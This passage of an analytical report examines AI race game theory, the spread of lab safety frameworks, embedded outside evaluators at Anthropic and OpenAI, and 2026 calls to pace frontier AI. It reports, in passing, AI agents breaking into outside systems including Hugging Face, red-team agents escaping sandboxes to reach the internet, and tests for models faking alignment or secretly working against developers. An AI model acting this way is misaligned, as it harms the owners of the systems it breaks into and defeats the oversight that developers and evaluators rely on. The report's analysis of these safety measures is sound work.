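- Trust, in which each state wants to pause if the other does, as in an assurance game.
- Safe Harmony, in which both pause.
- Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races to overtake it.

For two equal states with W = 1 and low uncertainty (0.1), the paper's formulas give boundaries at C ≈ 1.6 and C ≈ 8.9. Below 1.6, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both would be better off pausing but each races anyway. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in the Trust regime, and above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. If W is 0.7, so that the loser still gets something, the boundaries fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

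An advocate can do three things here. It can warn that a loss of control would be worse than the states think, which raises the perceived C. It can offer to share the benefits of winning, which lowers W. In the Trust regime, it can also reassure each side about the other. Government rhetoric sometimes works against these efforts. Aditya Sinha, a public policy professional writing in The New Indian Express, points out that President Trump's line "Whoever wins AI, wins" in effect sets W at its maximum.

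Sinha also calls Amodei's September essay a "Subversion document", because in it Amodei assumes that China will not stop and asks for export controls to keep it behind. Sinha objects that in this model Subversion ends when the laggard becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and a shortage of chips doesn't make it more afraid. The formulas support him. With W and uncertainty as before and a gap of 0.2, the laggard pauses once C passes about 3.6, and doubling the gap raises that figure to about 4.1, so a longer lead makes the laggard less willing to pause. But it also makes pausing much safer for the frontrunner, because the laggard's chance of beating a paused frontrunner falls from 38 to 8 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from nearly 6 per cent to about 1.

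Roussel and colleagues list several simplifications, including a single round of play and only two states. Their formulas also understate the downside of pausing, because they assume that when both states pause, one of them still wins safely, with no loss from the delay. "Pausing" here is closer to developing AI with every precaution than to a moratorium, which would also postpone the benefits. The true boundaries are therefore probably higher.

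### Races that unfold over time

Real competitors can speed up or slow down during a race. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms' top speed. Once the more capable firm's capabilities exceed the level that safety work has made safe, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits, and the risk can grow with that gap.

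Fudenberg and Koh use the term "pacing" for a strategy in which the leader races to a chosen distance beyond safety, then pauses until either safety or its rival catches up. Of these two strategies, only racing is an equilibrium when the risk is low, only pacing is when the risk is high, and both are when the risk is in between.

Suppose that when two firms race, each firm's profits grow by 10 per cent a year, that safety advances at half the firms' top speed, and that the yearly risk of disaster is constant once the firms get ahead of safety. If both firms slow down to match safety, their profits grow 5 percentage points a year more slowly. Both still do better than by racing forever if racing carries a risk of disaster above roughly 5 per cent a year. Even then, a firm may race if it expects the other to.

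As in the states' case, an advocate's reassurances could have the most effect when the risk is in the middle range. If the risk is low, rivals would ignore them, and if it is high, self-interest is enough to make rivals careful. Fudenberg and Koh don't model speech, so this is only a plausible reading. Nobody knows which range the actual race is in.

Fudenberg and Koh disagree with Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide their internal capabilities for a while, because a cheat can build a larger lead before its rival responds. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) finds that when the risk is high relative to profits, firms would prefer to stop if and only if their rivals stop. It also finds that imperfect monitoring turns this into a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out, hoping the other gives up first.

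The models disagree about whether knowing a rival's position makes a race safer because they make different assumptions about timing. Armstrong's teams choose only once, so they can use this knowledge only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can respond when a rival speeds up, so the knowledge also deters them from speeding up in the first place. Allowing firms to respond seems closer to how an industry that releases new models every few months works, and it supports advocates' calls for outside evaluators. A laboratory could still do harm by publicising how narrow its lead is.

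*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leader could pause alone for about 12 months before the follower overtakes it. But the calibration sets the follower's catch-up time at 12 months, so this estimate is close to an assumption. The model also starts the follower six months behind, and a laboratory with closer rivals would have less time.

### What one restrained laboratory achieves

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most direct estimate of what a lone advocate can do. In its model, three identical laboratories each choose what share of their computing power to use for capability research. More research lets a laboratory reach AI that surpasses human scientists sooner, which improves its chance of winning a commercial prize. A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. Gan sets the model's parameters so that racing laboratories use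 50 per cent of their computing power for research and face a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project.

If one laboratory cuts its research to 0.06 per cent, the share that would be best for the three jointly, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 per cent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 per cent. A common rule holding all three to 0.06 per cent would lower the chance to 6 per cent, so the one laboratory's cut achieves 27 per cent of the reduction that the rule would. If it cuts to 10 per cent instead, it achieves 30 per cent of the reduction from a rule holding all three to 10 per cent.

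Most of the benefit comes from the advocate's own slowdown. Each laboratory contributes a third of the danger when all three go at the same speed, so if the rivals had stayed at 50 per cent, the chance of catastrophe would still have fallen to about 61 per cent. Their slowing down accounts for the last four percentage points. But by Gan's formula for the prize, the advocate's chance of winning drops from one in three to about 1 per cent.

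If one laboratory falls back by putting safety first, its two rivals could either slow down or speed up. Each has a better chance of winning the prize, so it has more to lose in a catastrophe and a reason to slow down. But the two are also in a closer contest with each other, where an extra month's lead is worth more, which gives them a reason to speed up. For small acts of restraint, Gan finds that rivals slow down if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory would keep anyway, and speed up if it is worth less. His baseline ratio is exactly three. Nobody has measured this ratio for real companies, so we can't tell from the model whether modest restraint by one of them would make its rivals slow down or speed up.

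Gan describes his numbers as illustrative. In his model, each laboratory picks one research share for the whole period, so the advocate can't persuade the others to change theirs partway through.

### Safety gains that competitors spend on speed

An advocate might prefer to make safety easier for everyone to achieve instead of slowing down. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains a model by Robert Trager and four co-authors in which this can fail. If a breakthrough makes AI safer at every level of performance and every developer learns about it, developers can then build riskier, more capable systems to beat each other. This competition can cancel the entire safety improvement.

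The main exception is a developer that already operates at the highest practical level of performance. It cannot use better safety techniques to increase performance further, so they reduce its risk in full. Safety research may therefore be most useful when developers are reckless, and small advances may be wasted on those that are already fairly careful. In the model, a breakthrough can also increase total risk, but only under restrictive assumptions that Modeling Cooperation considers very unlikely to hold in practice.

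In Gan's model, faster racing cancels only part of the benefit of extra safety work. If every laboratory must devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety instead of 5, racing laboratories raise the share they use for research from 50 to 75 per cent, the most the rule allows, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 54 per cent. If safety research becomes more productive, faster racing typically cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit. Fudenberg and Koh are more optimistic because faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain in their model, though it never rules out racing. The two models differ largely on whether a developer can turn extra safety into extra speed. An advocate that gives away its safety research should probably expect competitors to use some of the benefit to move faster.

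Governments or investors could instead help the advocate itself, for example with cheaper computing power. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that if one developer is much more safety-conscious than the others, subsidising it can be better for safety than subsidising any of its competitors, depending on how the developers' separate risks combine. The paper warns that intuitions from such extreme cases may not apply to moderate ones, so a government that backed the slightly more careful of two companies couldn't count on a safer race.

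## Do rivals copy a competitor's safety practices?

In several of the race models, one careful competitor achieves far more if its rivals become careful too. The race to the top is a theory of how this could happen without a law or a treaty. A developer adopts a safety practice that its rivals lack, which attracts some engineers and customers. The rivals learn why they are losing people and contracts, and they adopt the practice once those losses outweigh its cost. The first developer then needs a new practice to stand out, so standards keep rising.

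Amodei adds that rivals can adopt technical safety methods as soon as someone publishes them, and that public analyses of risk help society oversee every developer. Neither effect depends on competition for staff, though that competition is the part of the theory that could influence a rival that doesn't care about safety.

### What recruits tell the companies they turned down

Amodei's main evidence comes from hiring. He writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that after a few candidates do this, the other companies become much more interested in X "almost without fail". He also reports similar effects with customers and the media.

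He doesn't say what X was in any of these cases, which companies became interested, or whether their interest led to a policy. He is better placed to know what candidates tell him than why a rival changed its mind.

thezvi likes the tactic but worries about a cascade. A candidate who wants a job at Anthropic has to fit its culture, and so cites X. The rival then gets a false impression of how much X matters to recruits. A new employee whose chief executive has just suggested a reason for their choice is also not the most reliable witness to it.

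A rival responds to what it believes recruits want, so an exaggerated preference for a safety practice can at first spread that practice as effectively as a real one. But if the rival adopts the practice and finds that it attracts nobody, it may quietly drop it.

The theory also implies that rivals are likely to copy visible, cheap practices first and leave out the expensive ones. Candidates can read a published policy, but they can't see how thoroughly a company runs its internal tests. Publishing a policy also costs a company little compared with delaying a model.

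Customers can also discourage rivals from copying a safety practice. In a reply to a critic, which thezvi reprints, Amodei says that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons block so many harmless questions that biologists joke about them, and that competitors sometimes advertise their models as more permissive. In this case the safer practice loses customers, so rivals gain by not copying it.

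### How safety frameworks spread

Safety frameworks are the best test of the theory because it is clear who went first. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* calls it the first of its kind and says that other leading companies then did the same.

Under the policy, Anthropic tests each model for dangerous capabilities, such as copying itself onto other computers or helping novices make biological weapons. It uses the results to assign the model an AI Safety Level (ASL). Each level requires stronger safeguards than the one below, and if the safeguards aren't ready, Anthropic holds the model back.

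OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Meta published a framework in February 2025, and xAI published a draft the same month. All four kept the basic design of tests tied to safeguards.

They were less consistent about who enforces the rules. In the newest comparison, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on evidence up to 3 June. The table lists their grades for safety frameworks and the date of each framework's first version.

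| Developer | First framework | Grade in July 2026 | A weakness the index identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | B− | It has withdrawn its pause commitments |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | C+ | Leaders can override the internal safety advisers |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | C | It is unclear who can halt a deployment against the executives' wishes |
| Meta | February 2025 | C− | Nobody audits compliance with the framework |
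| xAI | February 2025 (draft) | D | Crossing a danger threshold doesn't trigger any decision about deployment |

The earlier a company adopted a framework, the higher its grade. This could be because later adopters copied earlier frameworks but left out the burdensome commitments. But a company with little interest in safety would probably both adopt a framework late and write a weak one, whether or not it was copying anyone. Five companies are too few to distinguish between the two explanations.

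xAI's framework shows how much can get lost. A threshold is useful because something happens when a model crosses it. If nothing does, the company has a list of things to worry about.

Some rivals also went beyond what they copied from Anthropic. The index credits Google DeepMind with extending its framework to cover manipulation, misalignment and internal use of models. It rates OpenAI's risk assessment the best of the nine, partly because of its broad set of tests and varied outside testers. If rivals sometimes overtake Anthropic on particular practices, that is some evidence of a race to the top, though they may just have different strengths.

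### Summits, shared advisers and coming laws

Competition for recruits isn't the only possible reason why frameworks spread. Governments were asking for them at the same time.

Seven companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, two months before Anthropic's policy appeared. That autumn the British government asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The government's list of good practices began with "responsible capability scaling". OpenAI announced its preparedness team and its plan for a policy on dangerous capabilities in the week before the summit.

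At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to set thresholds beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. They also promised to publish frameworks by the following summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul summit. Meta and xAI, both signatories, published theirs around the Paris deadline.

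The timing suggests that the summits mattered more than recruits did, at least for Meta and xAI. Anthropic may still have influenced both companies, because it influenced the summits. Amodei presented the Responsible Scaling Policy at Bletchley, and the Seoul commitments have much the same structure. Anthropic's example may have reached Meta through governments, which asked sixteen companies to make similar commitments. If so, Anthropic's strategy worked, but through government requests rather than the market pressure in Amodei's theory.

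A government's request wasn't enough by itself. Mistral, a French developer, and Z.ai, a Chinese one, also signed at Seoul. More than two years later, the index still recommended that Mistral publish a full framework and reported that Z.ai had published none. Neither company appears to compete closely with Anthropic for staff, so their inaction is consistent with the idea that a summit works best on companies that also face pressure from rivals.

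Ideas can also pass between laboratories in simpler ways. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, made the general case for responsible scaling policies in September 2023, under its former name. According to METR's *Featured Research*, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all given it access to models. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results.

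Executives also talk to each other. In July 2026, Hassabis proposed an American-led standards body that would review frontier models for up to 30 days before release. According to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026), he had first shown the plan to nearly every major laboratory and had often discussed such matters with Amodei, a friend. Conversations between leaders may therefore explain similar policies at two companies as well as the labour market does.

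More recently, companies have had to prepare for legal duties. The index notes that five of them, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached, so these changes are weak evidence of voluntary copying.

The evidence for a race to the top would be stronger if a rival had adopted an expensive safety practice soon after Anthropic did, without a summit, scandal or law to prompt it. The spread of safety frameworks isn't such a case, but it does suggest that going first gave Anthropic a lot of influence over what other developers were later asked to write.

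### Can loosening spread as well?

Companies that match a rival's precautions might also relax their own when a rival does, and some safety frameworks explicitly allow this. In the October 2024 version of its policy, Anthropic reserved the right to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones, reasoning that its own contribution to the risk would then be small. OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025, which allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

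Clauses that let a developer relax its safeguards if rivals drop theirs have a reasonable argument behind them. A developer that keeps expensive safeguards after everyone else has dropped them may lose customers without preventing any attacks, since attackers can use a weaker product. A conditional promise can also deter rivals from cutting corners, as the threat of retaliation does in a repeated game.

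But the deterrent works only if the rival prefers careful competitors to careless ones. The clause won't deter a laboratory that thinks the risks are exaggerated. And if several companies have such a clause, a single reckless release could lead companies across the industry to relax their safeguards. OpenAI adopted the clause about six months after Anthropic, though the two companies may have arrived at the idea independently.

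Anthropic had also revised its promises without referring to any rival. In 2023 it committed to defining the requirements of ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. When it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections in May 2025, Obsolete objected that the promised definition of ASL-4 was missing. Anthropic answered that it had replaced that commitment in an October 2024 revision, and that its current policy defined the capability thresholds. Obsolete replied that Anthropic had not published the detailed "warning sign evaluations" that the original promise included.

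Not every revision weakened Anthropic's policy. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* describes a March 2025 change that tied new security protections to specific model abilities, such as helping a moderately resourced state develop chemical or biological weapons.

The largest retreat came with version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

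Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Amodei has since defended the new version as necessary for flexibility. The main argument is partly right, but some of the race models count against it. In Gan's model, a laboratory that nearly stops its capability research makes a catastrophe less likely even if no other laboratory does the same. Whether stopping alone makes the world safer depends on how reckless the rivals are, and Anthropic's argument assumes they are much more reckless than Anthropic.

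The critics focused on companies' ability to withdraw their own promises. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety campaigner, cites version 3.0 as one reason he doubts what Anthropic stands for, and the Future of Life Institute's first recommendation to the company is to reverse the change. Reviewers for the index called such retreats a "moving goalpost". Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said that companies were now planning to release systems even when doing so was demonstrably unsafe.

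According to the index, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have, like Anthropic, weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally, and some of the four have made the pledge depend on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as the voluntary system weakening before governments have replaced it with anything durable.

Not all of this can be blamed on Anthropic's example. OpenAI's clause came ten months before version 3.0, and all four companies faced the same change in circumstances. A promise to pause is easy to keep while dangerous capabilities are years away, but much harder once a model is close to having them. Each company might have backed out without being influenced by the others.

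Still, the episode is a problem for Amodei's theory. If rivals copy the leading safety advocate, dropping the pledge made it more acceptable for them to drop theirs. If they don't copy it on something this expensive, the race to the top doesn't extend to the practice that would matter most in an emergency.

The risk reports that partly replaced the pledge have at least exposed Anthropic to criticism it couldn't control. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February report on AI carrying out AI research, and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff about how much the model helped them. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and broad questions, and thought Anthropic had overlooked ways AI research could accelerate substantially. Published reviews like this are a check on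 Anthropic, but outside reviewers can't stop a training run.

### Embedded evaluators

The clearest recent case of copying began on 12 September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic, in his first pacing essay, to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

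Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators almost certainly prompted OpenAI's. Altman made the same promise on the same day and used Amodei's phrase, "employee-like access". OpenAI also had its own reason to act, since details of its agents' attack on Hugging Face had recently alarmed the industry and the public, but the attack doesn't explain why Altman chose that remedy, that day or that phrase. No engineer could yet have turned down a job at OpenAI over embedded evaluators, so he wasn't reacting to lost recruits, though he may have expected to lose some or to get bad publicity.

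OpenAI and Anthropic already used outside evaluators. Ten months earlier, OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) had described how independent assessors test the company's frontier models, and METR had been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. The pledges promised to change how much the outsiders could see. Two METR staff members and a researcher from another nonprofit had six days at OpenAI's offices to investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they described as significantly worse than a human researcher's.

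#### Anthropic's evaluators

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, drew complaints. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the evaluation directly. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess.

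Anthropic's own standards seem to agree with the letter. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic set out in October for outside evaluators: the expertise to notice when a test fails, for example because a model is pretending to be aligned; financial and operational independence; enough access to study training and safeguards; and freedom to publish. A paid business partner seems unlikely to meet the independence condition.

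METR takes no payment for evaluations, and reported in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can demand redactions in a few defined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks those redactions were justified.

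METR is the only evaluator at the highest of three access tiers, and even it cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' architecture. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit at the lowest tier, does narrow reviews and needs Anthropic's approval to publish them.

These terms came out of a negotiation. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. Anthropic then became more open. METR published its own proposed conditions, including private interviews with staff, the day before the announcement. Evaluators' independent funding and good reputation may have done as much to secure the access as competition between laboratories.

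#### OpenAI's evaluators

OpenAI announced agreements with four assessors on 16 November. Apollo Research will place six people inside the company for four months to test whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest training run using reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

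Set beside the September pledge, the agreements are much narrower.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague in alignment | Apollo may freely talk only to pre-approved staff |
| What they can see | Internal tools, roughly on a par with Anthropic's risk assessors | Selected models, data and documents, and no access to Slack, the internal messaging system |
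| Publishing | No veto, and redactions only in defined categories | Varies: Apollo will publish two reports with possible redactions, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Task | Risks, incidents and company practices | Four separate questions about alignment and safeguards |

The last row may matter most. So far, OpenAI has copied the name "embedded evaluators" and some of the access in Amodei's proposal. But thezvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the evaluators' main purpose in that proposal.

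In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says conversations with staff matter because employees can tell an evaluator what it has failed to look for. If someone not on Apollo's approved list approaches its team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers who worked closely on the Hugging Face investigation, and they also regard the arrangement as a retreat from Altman's promise.

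OpenAI says in its defence that no standard for embedded evaluation exists yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and can ask the company to confirm in writing what they have learned informally. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo may say so. The company can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. These protections are meaningful. Transluce is due to return for a broader assessment in early 2027.

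thezvi thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has delivered fully employee-like access, because even a well-meaning company has intellectual property to protect. But Anthropic has come closer, and the gap is large enough to matter. If the race-to-the-top theory is right, that gap should close, and OpenAI's next round of agreements should look more like METR's terms at Anthropic.

#### What the other companies did

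The White House accord has made it harder to tell whether AI companies are copying each other's safety practices. Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI joined Anthropic and OpenAI in signing it on 29 September, and the signatories agreed to independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. When OpenAI announced its four assessors, it linked them to the accord and didn't mention Altman's pledge. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, and California sued the company that same week over alleged losses of control of its AI.

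Google DeepMind has worked on a different kind of outside evaluation, in which the developer can't see the evaluator's questions. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes three of its researchers, who expect this to matter most for cybersecurity tests and tests by government bodies. Secret questions stop a company from training its model to pass, but they don't show how the company runs its training or responds to an incident. Hassabis's proposed standards body would likewise examine finished models before release. Neither approach places an outsider inside the company, but both could complement embedded evaluators.

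### Do companies keep voluntary commitments?

Copying a rival's safety promise doesn't make the race safer if companies then ignore it. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies' disclosures against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, but the average was a little over half. On protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, the average was 17 per cent, and 11 companies scored zero.

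A low score on that item may not mean poor security, because a company has good reasons not to publish the details of its defences. The method measures what a company can show the public. That still matters to outsiders deciding whether to trust a promise, since they have little reason to believe a commitment nobody can check.

The AI Safety Index covers more ground but measures compliance less directly. Its panel grades each company on 37 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies, and the institute averages the grades. On a scale where 4 is an A, the July 2026 scores were:

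| Company | Score | Grade | Grade in December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D− |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | not graded |

The Future of Life Institute opposes superintelligence, and its choice of indicators reflects that. Companies get credit for endorsing an October 2025 statement on superintelligence and for answering the institute's own survey. The five companies that answered the survey in 2026 hold the top five places in its ranking. This may be because careful companies are more willing to answer, or because answering shows the reviewers more of what a company does well. The reviewers also choose their own weights, so small differences, such as the one between Z.ai and Alibaba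 Cloud, aren't meaningful.

The panel found that public statements by the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI did not match their companies' commercial conduct and positions on legislation. All nine companies did badly on existential safety, which covers their plans for keeping very capable AI under control. The highest grade was a D+, which went to Anthropic and OpenAI.

Over a longer period, Anthropic's closest rivals have improved. In the first index, in 2024, Anthropic got a C and five other companies got D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, which cites IEEE Spectrum. By 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had both reached a C. The institute has changed its indicators since 2024, so the comparison is rough, but it fits a race to the top among companies that compete for the same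 researchers. The most recent changes fit less well, because between December 2025 and July 2026 only Meta's grade rose, while the grades of OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek fell.

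## Can one competitor's call to slow down slow the others?

On 22 March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It also called on governments to impose the pause if the laboratories wouldn't stop. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada thirteen days earlier.

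No leading laboratory announced a pause. Google said in May that it was already training Gemini, which it later presented as better than GPT-4. Musk announced xAI in July and released its first model, Grok, in November. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't be for some time, but he complained that the letter missed most of the technical nuance and gave no sign that it had changed his plans. So OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked without being influenced by it.

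Musk's position as a competitor didn't help the call. The proposed pause covered only the training of models more powerful than GPT-4, and his company had no model, so it could have spent the six months catching up without breaking the pause. He had warned about AI for years and may have been sincere. But other laboratories deciding whether to stop could learn little from his support, because his company had no work that it would have had to stop.

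Amodei still thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023, because nobody could have done much with the extra time. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so slowing down to study their alignment, he writes, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but he also values slower progress because it gives the public more time to decide how to use AI, and the public could have used an extra six months for that in 2023.

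### The calls of 2026

In July 2026, employees of the frontier developers published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The letter cites the leading companies' belief that they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress by an amount that is hard to predict. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by the blogger Zvi (thezvi), reports that the letter had 1,224 signatories a day after it appeared and that OpenAI and Anthropic soon endorsed it.

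Amodei also signed, according to the newsletter The AI Daily Brief. One criticism it lists is that the industry was asking Washington to stop work that the industry could in theory stop itself. That seems unfair to most of the signatories, since an engineer can't halt a training run. It applies better to Amodei, who can halt one at Anthropic, though not at OpenAI or Google.

Between July and September, the public learned that AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had broken into outside organisations' computer systems, mostly during security tests. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded the monitoring of its most capable models, which adds about 20 per cent to the computing power they use, according to Profile's *OpenAI на 2 недели приостановила обучение мощных моделей по соображениям безопасности*.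 Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused the riskier environments in which its models learn by trial and reward, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*.

Both companies had therefore slowed parts of their work before Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. He argued for slowing down now because AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly by helping to build its own successors, and because the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

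His plan had three steps:

1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not anyone followed.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked AI progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

The first step lets outsiders see what a company is doing, but only the other two would directly slow anyone down. Amodei acknowledges that some coordination in the second step faces legal obstacles and will need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products. So Anthropic committed to the step it could take alone, and the slowdown still depended on others.

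### How the other companies replied

Altman wrote that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and promised embedded evaluators at OpenAI. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India reported that neither endorsed the full plan and that Musk named no specific policy. Musk's company had raised $20 billion to speed up its infrastructure and AI development.

Accounts of Google DeepMind's position differ. Alberto, who writes the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, lists Demis Hassabis among the supporters, but Outlook India says that Google DeepMind did not endorse an industry slowdown and that Google's leaders continued to emphasise staying at the frontier. Both may be right, since Hassabis could support the idea without committing his company. However, Outlook India is not always careful, as it mistakenly describes the Hugging Face attack as happening during a joint project with OpenAI.

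Mark Zuckerberg was the least receptive. On 15 September he implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and mentioned that Meta had delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns, as ETV Bharat reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He seems to argue that a company can hold back a model when it finds a problem with it, and doesn't need to agree on a general pace with anyone. This would be enough if the only danger came from individual faulty models, but it doesn't address Amodei's first concern, that the industry is moving too fast for anyone to find the problems in time.

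### OpenAI's September pause and Amodei's second essay

OpenAI began its September pause around the 20th, after a configuration error had let a research model reach the internet. Its use of the pause gave at least one good answer to Amodei's old question about what a laboratory would do with extra time. According to the Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its restricted research environments, and they found unknown software flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI fixed what they found and resumed training on 1 October.

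On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to its flagship model. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns about Astra, and that the company wanted to weigh the model's capability against its unauthorised behaviour.

Amodei published his second essay on 30 November. In it he announced that Anthropic had postponed pre-training from November to January, and would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its security and alignment work by then. He also announced a 14-day wait before new models may help to build their successors, with an exemption for safety work. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

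In the same essay, Amodei rejects a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". thezvi objects that this mixes several claims. The worry about authoritarian states applies to a pause that China doesn't join, so he wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. Amodei also promises to stop if he ever comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, but thezvi finds no explanation of how Amodei would discover this. His rivals need these answers to know how far Anthropic would go if they agreed to slow down with it.

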